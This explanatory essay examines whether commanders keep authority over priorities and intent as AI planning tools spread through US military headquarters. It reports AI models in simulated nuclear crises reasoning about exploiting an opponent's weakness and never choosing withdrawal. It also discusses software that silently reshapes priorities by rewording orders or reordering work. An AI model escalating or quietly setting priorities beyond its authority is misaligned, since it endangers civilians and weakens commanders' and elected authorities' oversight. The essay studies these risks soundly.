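# Human authority over priorities and commander's intent in AI-assisted planning

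## Military planning, commander's intent and the AI tools now in use

In military planning, a headquarters turns a mission from a higher authority into orders for its own units. The commander holds the authority and is responsible for the result. Staff officers do most of the work, gathering information, preparing plans and writing orders. Armed forces, especially those of the United States, now use AI software in this work to summarise intelligence reports, draft orders, generate candidate plans and propose targets.

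The aims of an operation nearly always compete for limited aircraft, engineers and hours of darkness. Somebody has to set priorities by deciding which aim prevails and which risks and losses are worth accepting for it. Western armies regard that decision as the commander's. Software that filters, ranks and recommends raises the question of whether the commander still makes it in practice, and whether the commander should.

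### From mission to orders

Richards and Arrington (2026) argue in *The Machine Staff* that staffs exist because no commander can absorb all the information that bears on a large operation. Armies therefore divide the work among sections such as intelligence, operations and logistics. Each section keeps a running estimate, a constantly updated assessment of its own field. Richards and Arrington call this the basic unit of staff work because it is how a section turns raw information into a judgement the commander can use.

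The US Army's planning sequence, the military decision-making process, is typical of Western methods. It begins with receipt of the mission, when the staff collects the higher headquarters' order, maps and current estimates, and the commander gives initial guidance and divides the available time. An old rule of thumb is that a headquarters keeps a third of that time for its own planning and leaves the rest to its subordinates.

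In mission analysis, the staff identifies the stated and implied tasks in the order from higher headquarters and picks out the essential ones. It also studies the ground and the enemy, lists the limits on what the force may do, and separates facts from assumptions. The commander then approves a mission statement and issues a first version of the intent. The staff also settles at this stage the criteria it will later use to judge plans. The chief of staff normally proposes them, with a weight for each, and the commander adjusts them.

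Next the staff develops courses of action, which are candidate plans for carrying out the mission. Each must be feasible with the available forces, acceptable in its likely losses and use of resources, suited to the mission, complete, and different enough from the others to give the commander a real choice. Officers then war-game each plan move by move, with a colleague playing the enemy, and compare the remaining plans against the criteria, often in a table of weighted scores.

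The staff recommends one course of action. The commander may accept it, change it, merge it with another or send the staff back to do more work, and also decides which risks are acceptable. The staff then writes the orders. Subordinate commanders give a read-back, restating the order in their own words before they act on it, to expose any misunderstandings.

The formal decision comes late in this sequence, after the staff has made many smaller ones. A captain who marks a road as impassable during mission analysis rules out every plan that would have used it, and the commander may never hear about the road.

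### Commander's intent

Events soon overtake most plans, so commanders issue a short statement of what the operation is for. US joint doctrine, the military's official guidance on how it operates, defines commander's intent as a clear, concise expression of the operation's purpose and the military end state the commander wants. According to the definition, the statement should enable subordinates to achieve the desired results without further orders, even when the operation does not go as planned. US commanders may also use it to show where they will accept risk.

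In British Army doctrine, intent represents "what the commander wants to achieve and why", and it is the principal result of decision-making. The American wording presents intent mainly as guidance for people who will have to act later, without the same emphasis on it as the result of a decision. This difference matters once software can write a fluent intent statement in seconds, because a commander who signs one without working through the choice may have skipped the decision as well as the drafting.

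An invented example shows how intent differs from a task list. A brigade has to open a road to a town whose hospital will run out of generator fuel on Thursday night. Under the task list, the first battalion seizes the north bridge by 0600, the second battalion clears the road behind it, and engineers repair the culvert. In the statement of intent, the commander writes, "The purpose is to get the fuel convoy to the hospital by Thursday night. At the end I want one road open to heavy trucks and the enemy too far away to shell it. I accept that enemy units may escape to the east."

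At 0400 the enemy blows up the north bridge. A battalion commander with only the task list now has an order to seize a destroyed bridge. One who also has the intent can look for another crossing, find the south bridge standing, and go there without asking. If the enemy then retreats eastward in disorder, that commander also knows to put the convoy first, because the brigade commander has already ranked it above the pursuit. However, the three sentences of intent do not rank the convoy against the safety of the families who live beside the south bridge.

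The psychologist Gary Klein identified seven kinds of information that people communicate when they explain their intent: the purpose of the task, the objective, the sequence of steps, the reasons for the plan, the key decisions that may arise, the constraints, and outcomes to avoid, which he called antigoals. The American, British, Canadian, Swedish and NATO definitions in force around 2010 left out antigoals. This omission may matter little for human subordinates, since most officers do not need to be told to avoid damaging a hospital they are trying to supply. Software that searches for plans to meet a stated goal is less able to infer which outcomes to avoid when they are not specified.

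### The forms a priority takes

Commander's intent is too general to divide up artillery shells or flying hours, so commanders give units their priorities in more specific forms. The best known is the main effort, which is the unit or task that gets resources first because success depends on it most. Naming a main effort leaves less for everyone else. Priority of fires is narrower and determines whose request for artillery or air support comes first when two arrive together.

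Information requirements are the questions whose answers would change one of the commander's decisions. They guide what drones and analysts look for, so anything nobody has asked about tends to go unwatched. Target lists rank the enemy assets whose loss would most help the plan, while separate lists name places the force must not strike. A defended-asset list ranks what the force will protect. Accepted risk is a flank the commander has chosen to leave thinly defended, or a loss the commander has judged bearable. It is the least visible of these priorities and may appear in the order as a single sentence or not at all.

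A priority statement puts such decisions in writing: the ranking of aims, the limits and the accepted risks. Most operations have no single priority statement, so these decisions are recorded in different places and can conflict. Suppose a brigade's intent puts the convoy first, but its target list, left over from last week, puts enemy armour first. The gunners work from the target list, so they will fire at the armour.

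### Command, control and mission command

Command is the lawful authority to decide and to direct subordinates. Control means regulating forces through reports, timings, boundaries and corrections so that they carry out the decision. A program assists control when it tracks fuel and flags a late convoy, but it performs a function of command when its output settles whether the convoy matters more than a bridge, even if its makers call it an aid.

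Most Western forces say they use mission command, in which superiors state intent and limits and subordinates choose the method. It grew out of Prussian practice in the nineteenth century. Helmuth von Moltke, who led the Prussian general staff, held that commanders who wait for orders will never exploit a favourable situation. NATO armies began adopting the idea in the 1970s, and the alliance's top-level doctrine now bases it on trust and mutual understanding.

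Under mission command, the purpose can outrank the task. In Bosnia in the 1990s, the officers of NORDBAT 2, a Swedish-led battalion in the United Nations force, disregarded orders that conflicted with their mission of protecting civilians. That freedom depends on subordinates reading the intent correctly, and they often do not. In an experiment published in 2000, Lawrence Shattuck and David Woods gave company commanders a battalion order that included the battalion commander's intent, then changed the situation. The company commanders acted as their superior intended in only 34 percent of cases. Assessments of how well a machine can follow intent should take this low human baseline into account.

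### What the software does in a headquarters

"Decision-support system" is the broadest term for software that analyses information and proposes options, which a person may accept or reject. Many of these systems now contain a large language model, an AI model trained on large amounts of text that can read instructions and write text, including plans. In a headquarters, the model can summarise a night's reports, draft paragraphs of an order or turn a commander's guidance into candidate courses of action. An agent is a system built on such a model that pursues a goal over several steps and chooses its own sub-goals and tools. It might detect a new report, query two databases about it and put a revised option on the commander's screen without being asked.

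Richards and Arrington would first apply AI to the running estimate, where large staffs spend much of their time refining information. They propose that AI should shrink the part of a headquarters that produces information and leave largely intact the part that coordinates it and is accountable for it. They also warn that a small staff has less depth when a network fails or a section chief is lost. The proposal is sensible, but it assumes that producing information can be cleanly separated from setting priorities, when opening an estimate with fuel stocks and leaving refugees until the fourth page already ranks one above the other.

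### The tools in use in late 2026

The largest system is Palantir's Maven Smart System, which combines intelligence, maps, sensor data and targeting work on one platform. James Mazol, a senior Pentagon official, said in September 2026 that it had more than 100,000 users, up from about 50,000 in January, and linked the rise to the war with Iran. *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026) reports that it is spreading to all the commands and to the National Guard Bureau. In March, the Pentagon's leadership had ordered that Maven become a formal programme of record, with a settled place in the budget, by the end of the fiscal year.

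Vincent (2026) reports in *Marine Corps moves to expand Maven Smart System account access* that the Marine Corps widened its licence for the Maven Smart System on 1 October. The service has opened the system to all its commands and organisations, according to Terrill (2026) in *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide*. The Coast Guard is now pursuing it too, and *Coast Guard’s updated Force Design plan includes Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026) lists it among that service's modernisation projects. NATO has its own version, MSS NATO, which its communications and information agency bought in March 2025 for Allied Command Operations, the part of the alliance that plans and runs its missions.

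Maven now supports logistics, readiness and budgeting as well as targeting, according to the article *Cameron Stanley* (Edwards, 2026). Stanley, the Pentagon's AI chief, has said that it replaced "six, eight, ten" older data-analysis systems, as reported in *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app* (Croxton, 2026). With so many systems consolidated into one, a single set of defaults, such as what a screen shows first or how a list sorts, can reach many headquarters at once.

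Responsibility for the programme is currently hard to trace from outside. The office that houses it, the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO), became the Super Intelligence Office in autumn 2026, after a presidential order replaced the term "artificial intelligence" in federal usage. Existing programmes continue under the new name. *Questions about DOD's frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand* (Vincent, 2026) quotes Savan Kong, a former defence official, as saying that "who runs a program like Maven isn't a minor detail", and reports that Pentagon spokespersons declined to confirm who now directs it.

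Thunderforge is smaller and closer to planning in the strict sense. The Defense Innovation Unit, the Pentagon's link to commercial technology firms, gave the prototype contract to Scale AI in March 2025, with Anduril and Microsoft as partners. The first customers were Indo-Pacific Command and European Command (DefenseScoop, 2025). The unit described Thunderforge's uses as "campaign development, theater-wide resource allocation, and strategic assessment" (quoted in Defense One, 2025), and allocating resources across a theatre means setting priorities.

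According to Defense One's *INDOPACOM brings AI to wargaming exercise* (2025), Indo-Pacific Command tried some of Thunderforge's functions at a tabletop exercise in June and planned to use the tool in its annual headquarters exercise that year. Thunderforge is designed to have several AI agents examine a war plan in parallel, each from the standpoint of a different military domain, and flag weaknesses that the planners may have missed. beSpacific's *Thunderforge Brings AI Agents to Wargames*, which reposts an IEEE Spectrum article, describes it as experimental and still in its early stages in 2025. Scale AI has since advertised "real-world results" at both commands in *Test More Courses of Action (COAs) and Plan 36% Faster*, but this is sales material and poor evidence of how far the commands rely on the tool.

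GenAI.mil is a general platform, open in principle to everyone in the department. It began in December 2025 with Google's Gemini, and CDAO promised further models for all civilians, contractors and military personnel in its announcement, *The War Department Unleashes AI on New GenAI.mil Platform* (2025). Vincent (2026) reports in *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal* that Grok and ChatGPT were added at the end of August 2026. Richards and Arrington expect the addition of ChatGPT to bring such models into document-heavy planning and logistics work. An officer can ask a chatbot to draft a mission analysis even though it is not a planning system, and the commander who reads the draft may not know a chatbot was used.

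The newest of the four is Agent Network, which the Pentagon unveiled on 25 June 2026, as MeriTalk reported. The CDAO leads it with the Pacific, Southern and European commands, and the contractors include Palantir and a newer firm, Lumbra. Its agents continuously scan intelligence and operational systems and turn what they find into options for commanders "within seconds", according to the Department of War release *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting*. The CDAO says on its website that Agent Network covers work "from campaign planning to kill chain execution". The kill chain is the sequence of steps from finding a target to striking it.

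The department also states that Agent Network does not select or strike targets autonomously and that commanders remain in charge of every decision. This may well be true of the decisions that reach them, but the assurance does not cover which of the night's ten thousand reports become options. A defence intelligence security official outside the programme was enthusiastic about agents in general but told Defense One (*Agentic-AI tools aim to give US commanders new target options ‘within seconds’*, 2026) that keeping track of how each one performs is a major challenge.

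NATO is at an earlier stage with language models in wargames. *From Strategy to Code* (2025), by NATO's Joint Warfare Centre in Norway, describes a first experiment that the centre held in November 2025 to find out whether teams of people and AI are viable there.

### Where else a priority can come from

None of these tools has the authority to set priorities, but any of them can do so in effect. A summary can leave out a report that would have changed the commander's mind. In mission analysis, a model may read an implied task into the higher order or miss one. A tool that generates courses of action determines which options are available, and a tool that compares them needs weights, which may come from the chief of staff, a vendor's default settings or patterns in old plans. When the commander decides, the option at the top of the screen has an advantage over the one at the bottom. A drafting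 tool can change "if possible" to "must" in an order, and during execution an agent may reorder the work as new data arrives.

Staff officers have always had this kind of influence, but a commander can ask the major who chose the weights to explain them, and usually knows the major well enough to judge the answer. With software, the choice may have been made by an engineer who has never seen the headquarters, or by nobody in particular. At which points in the process can something other than the commander set a priority, and what would the commander need in order to notice and overrule it?

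## Tacit, contextual and political knowledge in setting priorities

To overrule a software-generated priority, a commander must either know something the output omits or want something different. Much of what commanders know when they rank aims never reaches the staff's documents. They cannot put some of it into words, some has never been recorded, and superiors often prefer not to put the political part in writing.

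### What a commander draws on

Tacit knowledge is knowledge a person uses but cannot fully put into words. The philosopher Michael Polanyi described it by saying "we can know more than we can tell". Gary Klein, the psychologist who analysed statements of intent, encountered it when he began studying how fire chiefs make decisions under pressure. According to ShadowBox Training's *A Primer on Recognition Primed Decision-Making (RPD)*, the first chief he interviewed told him "I don't make decisions" and said he just followed protocol.

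*Rapid Decision Making on the Fire Ground*, the study that came out of this work, found evidence that commanders had compared two or more options at fewer than 12 percent of decision points. Mostly they recognised the fire as a familiar type and knew what to do. Klein (2008) recalls that several researchers, working separately, reached similar conclusions. They and their colleagues studied groups that included Navy commanders and the leaders of small Army units.

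Planning staffs seem to work this way too. Schmitt and Klein argue in *A Recognitional Planning Model* that the Army's and Marine Corps' step-by-step planning models do not match what skilled planners do, and that staffs usually ignore them to go faster. If so, a table of weighted scores may record a justification that the staff wrote after the commander had chosen. Software meant to learn the commander's priorities from such tables would then learn the justification instead.

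Suppose the brigade commander who has to get fuel to a hospital by Thursday night reads three reports of a quiet road and moves the reserve company to the head of the convoy. When asked why, she says the road is too quiet. She has put the convoy's protection above its speed because the situation resembles earlier ambushes, although she could not list them. The Prussian theorist Carl von Clausewitz called this rapid grasp of a situation *coup d'œil*. *AI, Automation Bias, And The Defence Of Clausewitzian Command Judgement* (Brittain-Hale and Soldaat, 2026) stresses that officers acquire it by repeatedly exercising their own judgement.

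Other knowledge is easy to put into words, but nobody enters it in a database. A readiness report may show a battalion at 92 percent strength when its commander knows that it buried eleven soldiers last week and will not attack well on Thursday. Wilcox and Metcalf (2026), in *AI Command and Staff*, argue that good commanders have an emotional bond with their troops that comes from intuitively understanding their morale and capabilities. Commanders may also know how reliable a partner is. If the coalition's table lists six patrol boats, a commander who knows the partner's admiral personally may expect only two to arrive. She is unlikely to enter that estimate in a system the admiral's staff can read.

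Political knowledge covers what allies expect, how many losses a government will tolerate, and what superiors want but have not written down. For example, *MA-Bench* (Lafuente-Mercado, Sincero and colleagues, 2026) uses ten invented crises to test how well language models analyse a mission. In one of them, Gulf Guardian, Russia and China have vetoed a United Nations force to protect Cuban civilians, and the United States acts anyway. The headquarters running the rescue also has to prepare plans for regime change, to use only if national leaders give the order. The commander has to keep the two efforts apart, even though combining them would save work, because any sign of a merger would support the charge that the rescue is a pretext for invasion.

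In that case the planning documents contain the warning, but often they don't. A minister may hope that the fuel reaches the hospital before a summit on Friday, or a government may be ready to leave the coalition if a ship is sunk, and the commander learns this from a phone call or from a visitor's questions. Goldfarb and Lindsay (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence in War*, expect that even junior personnel will have to follow a changing political situation and guide their AI systems accordingly.

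### Prediction and judgement

*Prediction and Judgment* (Goldfarb and Lindsay, 2022) makes the best-known argument for keeping people in charge of priorities. It starts from the economics of technology. When bread becomes cheaper, people buy more butter to go with it. Similarly, machine learning makes prediction easier, so the good data and clear judgement that go with prediction become more valuable. The paper concludes that heavier military use of AI will make people more important in war.

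Their 2020 paper breaks a decision into data, prediction, judgement and action. Prediction means filling in missing information, such as whether a blurred shape is a tank or where a unit will be tomorrow. Judgement means specifying how good or bad each outcome would be. *Artificial Intelligence And the Human Context of War*, Goldfarb and Lindsay's summary of their 2022 study for The National Interest, gives the example of an umbrella. A machine can predict rain, but a person has to decide whether avoiding the risk of getting wet is worth the trouble of carrying an umbrella.

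Suppose the convoy can cross the south bridge and arrive on time, or take a longer road and arrive a day late. A model puts the chance that the enemy shells the bridge during the crossing at 20 percent. Let *F* be the harm to the families beside the bridge if that happens, and *H* the harm to the hospital's patients from a day's delay. On expected harm alone, the commander should use the bridge if 0.2 × *F* is less than *H*, which means if *F* is less than five times *H*. A better model might lower the estimate to 15 percent, and so raise the limit from five to about 6.7, but it would still not supply *F* or *H*.

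Goldfarb and Lindsay leave room for machines in some decisions that involve values. If a commander can define in advance the conditions under which each action should follow, one judgement can cover many cases, and a machine can apply it to each of them. They expect this in logistics and administration, where data are plentiful and the goals clear. They leave strategy and command to people, since the data there are poor and the judgements difficult. Intelligence and planning fall in between. Data may be abundant there, but somebody has to notice when a change in the mission has made them irrelevant.

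Lindsay (2023) adds in *War Is from Mars, AI Is from Venus* that commercial AI owes much of its success to stable institutions, which war tends to lack. An online shop can learn from millions of similar transactions and rely on courts to enforce its contracts, whereas a headquarters may face only one river crossing of a particular kind, against an enemy who is trying to corrupt the data.

The argument is dated in one respect, because it treats prediction and judgement as separate steps and assumes a person can receive the prediction and then add the judgement. A language model that drafts a course of action combines the two in the same paragraph. If the draft sends the convoy over the south bridge, it implies that *F* is less than five times *H*, whether or not anybody chose that ratio. The two are still distinct, but the commander now has to find the judgement in the text before she can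 replace it.

### Three roles at U.S. Forces Japan

In *AI Is Being Misunderstood as a Breakthrough in Planning. It's Not*, Christopher Denzel (2026), a Marine Corps planner at U.S. Forces Japan, describes how planners there used language models throughout the design of a campaign to transform the command. The command has to keep forces ready, manage an alliance, carry out policy and conduct diplomacy, often at the same time. These jobs come from different authorities and have different measures of success. The planners worked mostly on classified networks, where they used Anthropic's Claude Sonnet through the Maven Smart System. They also tried Ask Sage, a platform with models from several companies.

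The models repeatedly produced tidy accounts of the command's roles, missions and functions, with tasks sorted and objectives grouped. Each account failed at a different point, usually because it placed one role beneath another. A hypothetical account built around readiness for war might class daily dealings with the Japanese government as support activities, although a diplomat would say the bases are open because of them.

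New versions took little effort to produce, so the planners generated several competing ones and examined where each failed. They then recommended that the commander give up on a single account. The command kept three roles, each with its own missions and functions, and set priorities separately within each role, with no overall hierarchy.

Denzel draws the general lesson that priority is "not discovered in the data, but asserted by an authority". He warns that AI makes balanced, defensible plans so easy to produce that a staff can brief one before anybody has decided what should give way. This is plausible, and he reports seeing staffs treat coherent AI recommendations as an acceptable substitute for a decision. But the account comes from a participant, does not include the prompts or outputs, and does not compare the results with what the same planners would have found on their own. Denzel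 also does not report whether anyone asked the models if the command needed a single hierarchy.

The outcome also fits awkwardly with his wider argument that campaigns succeed through deliberate imbalance, since here the commander declined to rank the roles. Not ranking them may well be right for a headquarters that answers to several authorities, but it postpones part of the problem, because someone will have to rank them if an alliance negotiation and a missile alert need the same forty planners at the same time.

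### The exercise in which nobody mentioned Taiwan

Wilcox and Metcalf describe a case from the US Army War College. On 1 July 2025, Army strategists on their basic course took part in a national security exercise. In the scenario, China had carried out a cyber-attack, and the students had to propose American policy positions in response, with help from Donovan, a Scale AI system that runs a language model. Their final proposal was far less aggressive than Donovan's initial recommendation.

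The lead facilitator then remarked that student proposals had failed to address Taiwan ever since it stopped being a popular topic in the news. The students had left Taiwan out for the whole event, and Donovan had not prompted them to consider it. Neither the scenario nor the student papers mentioned it.

Wilcox and Metcalf treat this as a failure of abductive reasoning, the ability to infer something when no precedent points to it. They argue that generative models lack this ability by design and that no amount of prompting will supply it. The exercise cannot support so broad a conclusion, because the human students missed Taiwan too. The facilitator had watched earlier groups and noticed a pattern across exercises that neither the students nor the model had seen. Wilcox and Metcalf report no trial in which the model worked alone, and no prompt that asked what the group had overlooked. They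 call the evidence from their wargames "anecdotal and experiential".

Their explanation that nothing would have suggested Taiwan to the model is also doubtful. Any large language model has trained on a great deal of text that connects Chinese pressure on the United States with Taiwan, so the model more likely had the association and did not use it. The model was also old. On 1 July it was probably GPT-4o, which OpenAI had released in May 2024. Wilcox and Metcalf name GPT-4o as the model behind Donovan in a game on 18 July, where a flawed machine plan anchored the players.

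### Missing information and open choices

The Taiwan exercise and the planning in Japan point to different problems, although both are often cited as evidence that machines cannot set priorities. In the exercise, a relevant fact was absent from the discussion. Adding "consider Taiwan" to the prompt would probably have prevented that failure. In principle, better data, or a model that makes better use of what it has learned, can supply missing information.

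In Denzel's account of Japan, the planners knew what the roles were but lacked a decision about how the roles related to one another. Further reports could not have supplied that decision, because it was an open choice that even a system with perfect information would face.

Whether a headquarters faces an open choice or a missing fact depends partly on its level. In Gulf Guardian, whether to plan for regime change is an open choice for the President. Once the President has decided, the decision is a fact for the commander below, who may not have heard about it. Much of what seems to be political judgement in a brigade is missing information of this kind. Somebody higher up has already ranked the aims but has not written the ranking down. A system with access to the relevant conversations could supply the ranking, although the people in those conversations may have good reasons to exclude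 the system.

### What the models of 2026 can infer

If missing information were the only problem, commanders would want to know how quickly that problem is shrinking. Current models pick up a good deal of unstated context but also omit much that a careful officer would want.

MA-Bench is the closest test to a headquarters' own work. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues, most of whom work at Scale AI, gave twenty models ten to twelve staff documents for each invented crisis and asked for a mission analysis of up to 3,000 words. Experts wrote 1,257 pass-or-fail items for grading the analyses. The best model, Muse Spark 1.3, passed 62 percent of them. Across the models, the pass rate for the points a good analysis should contain was 58 percent when a single document stated the answer, 49 percent when the model had to combine several facts, and 33 percent when it had to infer a planning judgement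 that was not in any document.

Six in ten of the failures were omissions. In one analysis of Gulf Guardian, Claude Opus 5 listed the regime's weaknesses and separately called for the release of evidence about the killings, but it never explained how protecting civilians would weaken the regime. The models did worst, at 31 percent, on the commander's information requirements, the step at which a staff would have the best chance of noticing that Taiwan had been left out.

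These figures have no human baseline, so nobody knows what an experienced staff would score under the same word limit. The limit accounts for part of the shortfall. When Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues removed it, GPT-6 Astra's weighted score rose by 0.078, on a scale where a perfect analysis earns 1. Models are also improving, as GPT-6 Astra scored 0.115 higher than the older GPT-5.4, but more reasoning time made no consistent difference.

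MA-Bench also gives the model the evidence it should draw inferences from. Facts missing from that evidence are a harder case, and the relevant research concerns everyday errands. Sirdeshmukh and Wetter (2026), in *Implicit Intelligence*, gave 16 models simple requests with hidden requirements. For example, a request to delete old documents plainly should not cover files without a backup. The best model, GPT-5.2-pro, met every requirement in 48.3 percent of 205 scenarios. The models could discover the requirements by exploring the simulated device, so they often failed because they did not look. The score probably understates performance in ordinary use, because Sirdeshmukh and Wetter discarded any scenario that every model passed.

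There is some evidence that models hold the missing fact but fail to apply it. Asked whether to walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away, most models answer "walk", although the car has to be there. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Says Walk*, asked such questions in pairs, with the hidden constraint present in one version and absent in the other. A model that reasons about the constraint should change its answer between the two. In the ten models tested, the constraint influenced decisions but did not determine them, and ordinary scoring overstated every model's performance. The method would transfer well to planning. A model that recommends caution near a hospital may recommend caution everywhere, and a tester can check this by removing the hospital from the map and seeing whether the recommendation changes.

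*LLMs Know the Constraint But Do Not Use It* (2026) reports that a probe (a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activity) detected the constraint with 88 percent accuracy in GPT-OSS-20B, a small open model. When the researchers copied in internal activity from a prompt that stated the constraint, the answer hardly changed. In Qwen3-14B, another open model, the same operation shifted the answer strongly towards the correct one. So stating what matters explicitly may correct the omission in one model and do little in another. Both models are much smaller than those a headquarters would choose, but a failure to use knowledge fits the Taiwan exercise better than a lack of knowledge does.

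Inferring what a superior wants but has not written down is a separate test, because it depends on one person's preferences. Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *JARVIS-Bench*, collected four to six weeks of daily logs from 42 people, expanded them with synthetic events, and asked 54 models to predict each person's answers to 100 four-option questions, on which guessing would score 25 percent. The best model scored 55.0 percent from the long record, and 73.2 percent when it also had a personal profile and a deliberately vague summary of the person's survey answers. Records of behaviour helped considerably more than people's descriptions of themselves. A chief of staff who has watched a commander for a year has similar evidence, but nobody has measured how well chiefs of staff predict their commanders' preferences.

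Models can sometimes extract tacit knowledge that experts cannot express. In *Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves*, Cho, Funk and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-4o, the model from the War College, records of how expert and novice maths tutors had responded to pupils' mistakes, and had it write out the experts' decision steps. Novices given these steps came closer to expert performance than novices given the steps experts had described in interviews. This challenges the idea that machines cannot access tacit knowledge. It is uncertain whether the finding extends to command, because the data set held 700 short conversations of the same kind, while a division commander may decide which of two towns to give up only once in a career.

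The best evidence that models can consider political context comes from *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026). GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played rival national leaders in 21 simulated nuclear crises. They wrote about 780,000 words of reasoning, much of it about reputation, resolve and what the other side would believe. One passage reads: "State Beta may interpret our signal as weakness, which we can exploit". Payne describes such assessments as unprompted, though the design raised the subject by requiring the models to assess the opponent's intentions and credibility every turn.

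Payne's results also show that a model can notice a political consideration without giving it the weight a government would. No model ever chose accommodation or withdrawal, even under acute pressure, and the taboo on nuclear use did little to restrain them. A model can likewise discuss an ally's fears at length and still rank them lower than an elected leader would accept.

### When experienced judgement fails

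Real commanders make mistakes in the same areas as the machine, though the comparison so far has assumed an ideal one. In Shattuck and Woods's experiment, company commanders usually failed to act as their superior intended. Goldfarb and Lindsay mention the scandals over targeting errors and prisoner abuse in Iraq and Afghanistan as lapses of judgement by junior personnel.

Political forecasting has an especially poor record. Mazarr (2016), in *Book Review*, recounts the psychologist Philip Tetlock's finding that foreign policy experts forecast no more accurately than "monkeys throwing darts". In a recent military example, Russian leaders failed to plan for determined resistance when they invaded Ukraine in 2022. Goldfarb and Lindsay blame the leaders' insularity more than the quality of the data. They add that almost everyone else, working from the best assessments available, overestimated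 Russia and underestimated Ukraine.

Klein's fire chiefs may have been right so often because they got quick and frequent feedback. A chief who misreads a fire sees the floor give way within minutes, and there is another fire the next week. A general who misjudges how many casualties an ally will bear may learn this only two years later, when the error is hard to separate from everything else that went wrong. Intuition is therefore likely to be most reliable on matters like the state of a road or the mood of a battalion, and least reliable on alliances and enemy resolve. Yet officers most often claim that the machine lacks context when the subject is alliances or enemy resolve.

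Most of these failures, however, are failures of prediction. Moscow was wrong about what Ukrainians would do, and a better forecast might have changed the plan. A commander who distrusts her own intuition about such questions has good reason to want a machine's estimate as well.

### What more information leaves undecided

Suppose the planning system had the missing information about the battalion's morale, the admiral's two boats and the minister's summit, and its 20 percent estimate for the south bridge were as good as an estimate can be. The brigade commander would still have to decide how much danger to the families by the bridge to accept for the sake of the hospital's fuel. Two commanders with the same forecast could choose differently without either making an error of fact.

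Such pure cases may be rare, since many disputes about priorities in a headquarters are disputes about facts. If staff learn by phone that the hospital has fuel until Saturday, the convoy can take the longer road, and nobody needs to weigh patients against families. Better information can remove a conflict between aims, which is a strong reason to seek it before choosing. It cannot do so when both aims are urgent and the resources cover only one.

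A more serious objection is that software could learn to predict the commander's choice. A system given fifty of her past decisions may predict the fifty-first, and the scores in JARVIS-Bench suggest that such predictions will improve. This could work well for routine matters, as a form of the prespecified judgement that Goldfarb and Lindsay allow. But the prediction can be right only if the commander already has a settled preference. In a new situation she may not have one until she has thought about the families and the patients, and the system would then be extending her old decisions to a case she has never considered. She might also review her past decisions and decide that she had been wrong.

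A machine can still rank the convoy above the families in a second, and many thoughtful officers might endorse that ranking. Denzel calls the imposition of priority "an inherent, and human, function of command", and Goldfarb and Lindsay write that only humans can answer questions about values, goals and priorities. By itself, the argument from open choices shows only that someone or something has to choose, because the data do not determine the priorities. The claim that a human commander should choose also depends on who has the authority to make the choice and can answer for its consequences.

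## Responsibility for priorities in law, doctrine and policy

Commanders get their authority from a government and, under US Army doctrine, hold it "by virtue of rank or assignment". They can delegate this authority but remain responsible for the result. On this view, only someone who can be held accountable should decide, for example, that a fuel convoy matters more than families near a bridge.

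The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which sets American policy on AI in national security, defines the chain of command as a "properly designated succession of individuals" through which authority flows. Software is not an individual, so it cannot hold a place in that chain. Only people may therefore set priorities today, but a legislature could change the law, so the claim that people should set them needs a justification beyond current law.

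### Why the person who ranks must be answerable

Suppose the brigade commander sends the convoy over the south bridge and enemy shells kill four people in the houses beside it. The residents did not agree to the risk. Their relatives are owed at least an explanation from someone who weighed the residents' safety against the lives of the hospital's patients, and who can lose a career or go to prison if that judgement was reckless. A program cannot fill this role because nobody can punish it, even if it prints reasons, and neither can its maker, who can pay damages but did not make the decision.

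Elected authorities also need to be able to trace and correct the choice. The White House memorandum bases public trust in the armed forces on "an unbroken chain of command and accountability" that begins with the democratic process. A minister who thinks brigades are accepting too much risk to civilians can issue new guidance or dismiss a commander, but if the ranking came from a default setting, she first has to discover that the setting exists.

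Traceability is a good reason to keep records and to name an owner for every setting, but it does not by itself require a person to do the ranking. Software keeps logs, while commanders forget and their staffs may write the justification afterwards. One change to a shared platform could also correct every headquarters at once, which no minister can do with human judgement.

### If a machine's ranking cost fewer lives

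If, over a hundred comparable decisions, routes chosen by experienced commanders led to 60 civilian deaths and routes chosen by a model led to 45, insisting on the commanders' choices would result in 15 more civilian deaths. Having a named officer to blame would not benefit the people killed.

People sometimes overrule a machine that is right. In 1988 the American cruiser Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655, killing all 290 people aboard. *What is Human in Judgment* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) says that the ship's Aegis combat system had correctly identified a civilian airliner and that the crew, under extreme stress, substituted their own mistaken judgement. The crew got a fact wrong, so the case supports trusting machines more on identification than on priorities, but it also shows how much harm a human veto can do.

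One reply is that "fewer deaths" already contains a ranking. The model might reach 45 by sending more soldiers down a mined road, or by delaying the fuel so that patients die a week later and nobody counts them. Somebody has to decide whose deaths count and over what period. This reply holds when the model's plan trades one group's safety for another's, but it fails if the plan is better for civilians, patients and soldiers alike.

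In that case a responsible commander ought to use the model, and she can do so without giving up responsibility. She can order it to choose convoy routes within stated limits, and then answer for the order and the evidence behind it. A ship's captain does much the same when he switches on an automatic gun against incoming missiles. Goldfarb and Lindsay allow this kind of prespecified judgement for routine matters.

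A commander will sometimes reject a machine's ranking of priorities when it is better than her own. Even if the army makes her justify the override, some people will die who would have lived had she accepted the machine's ranking. Defenders of human authority have to accept those deaths in order to keep the ability to stop a system that fails in a way not seen in its past performance. Whether this is justified depends on how often each kind of failure happens. The argument from accountability therefore supports a fairly modest rule, that a person must be responsible for the ranking, and leaves open whether a person must produce it.

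### When a signature carries no control

A person responsible for setting priorities can end up merely approving a ranking. Madeleine Clare Elish described the danger in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019). A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the passengers. In a moral crumple zone, a person absorbs the blame when an automated system they had little control over fails. One of her cases is the 1979 nuclear accident at Three Mile Island. A relief valve was stuck open, but a light in the control room led the operators to think it had closed. The operators took much of the blame, although the light showed only that the signal to close had been sent.

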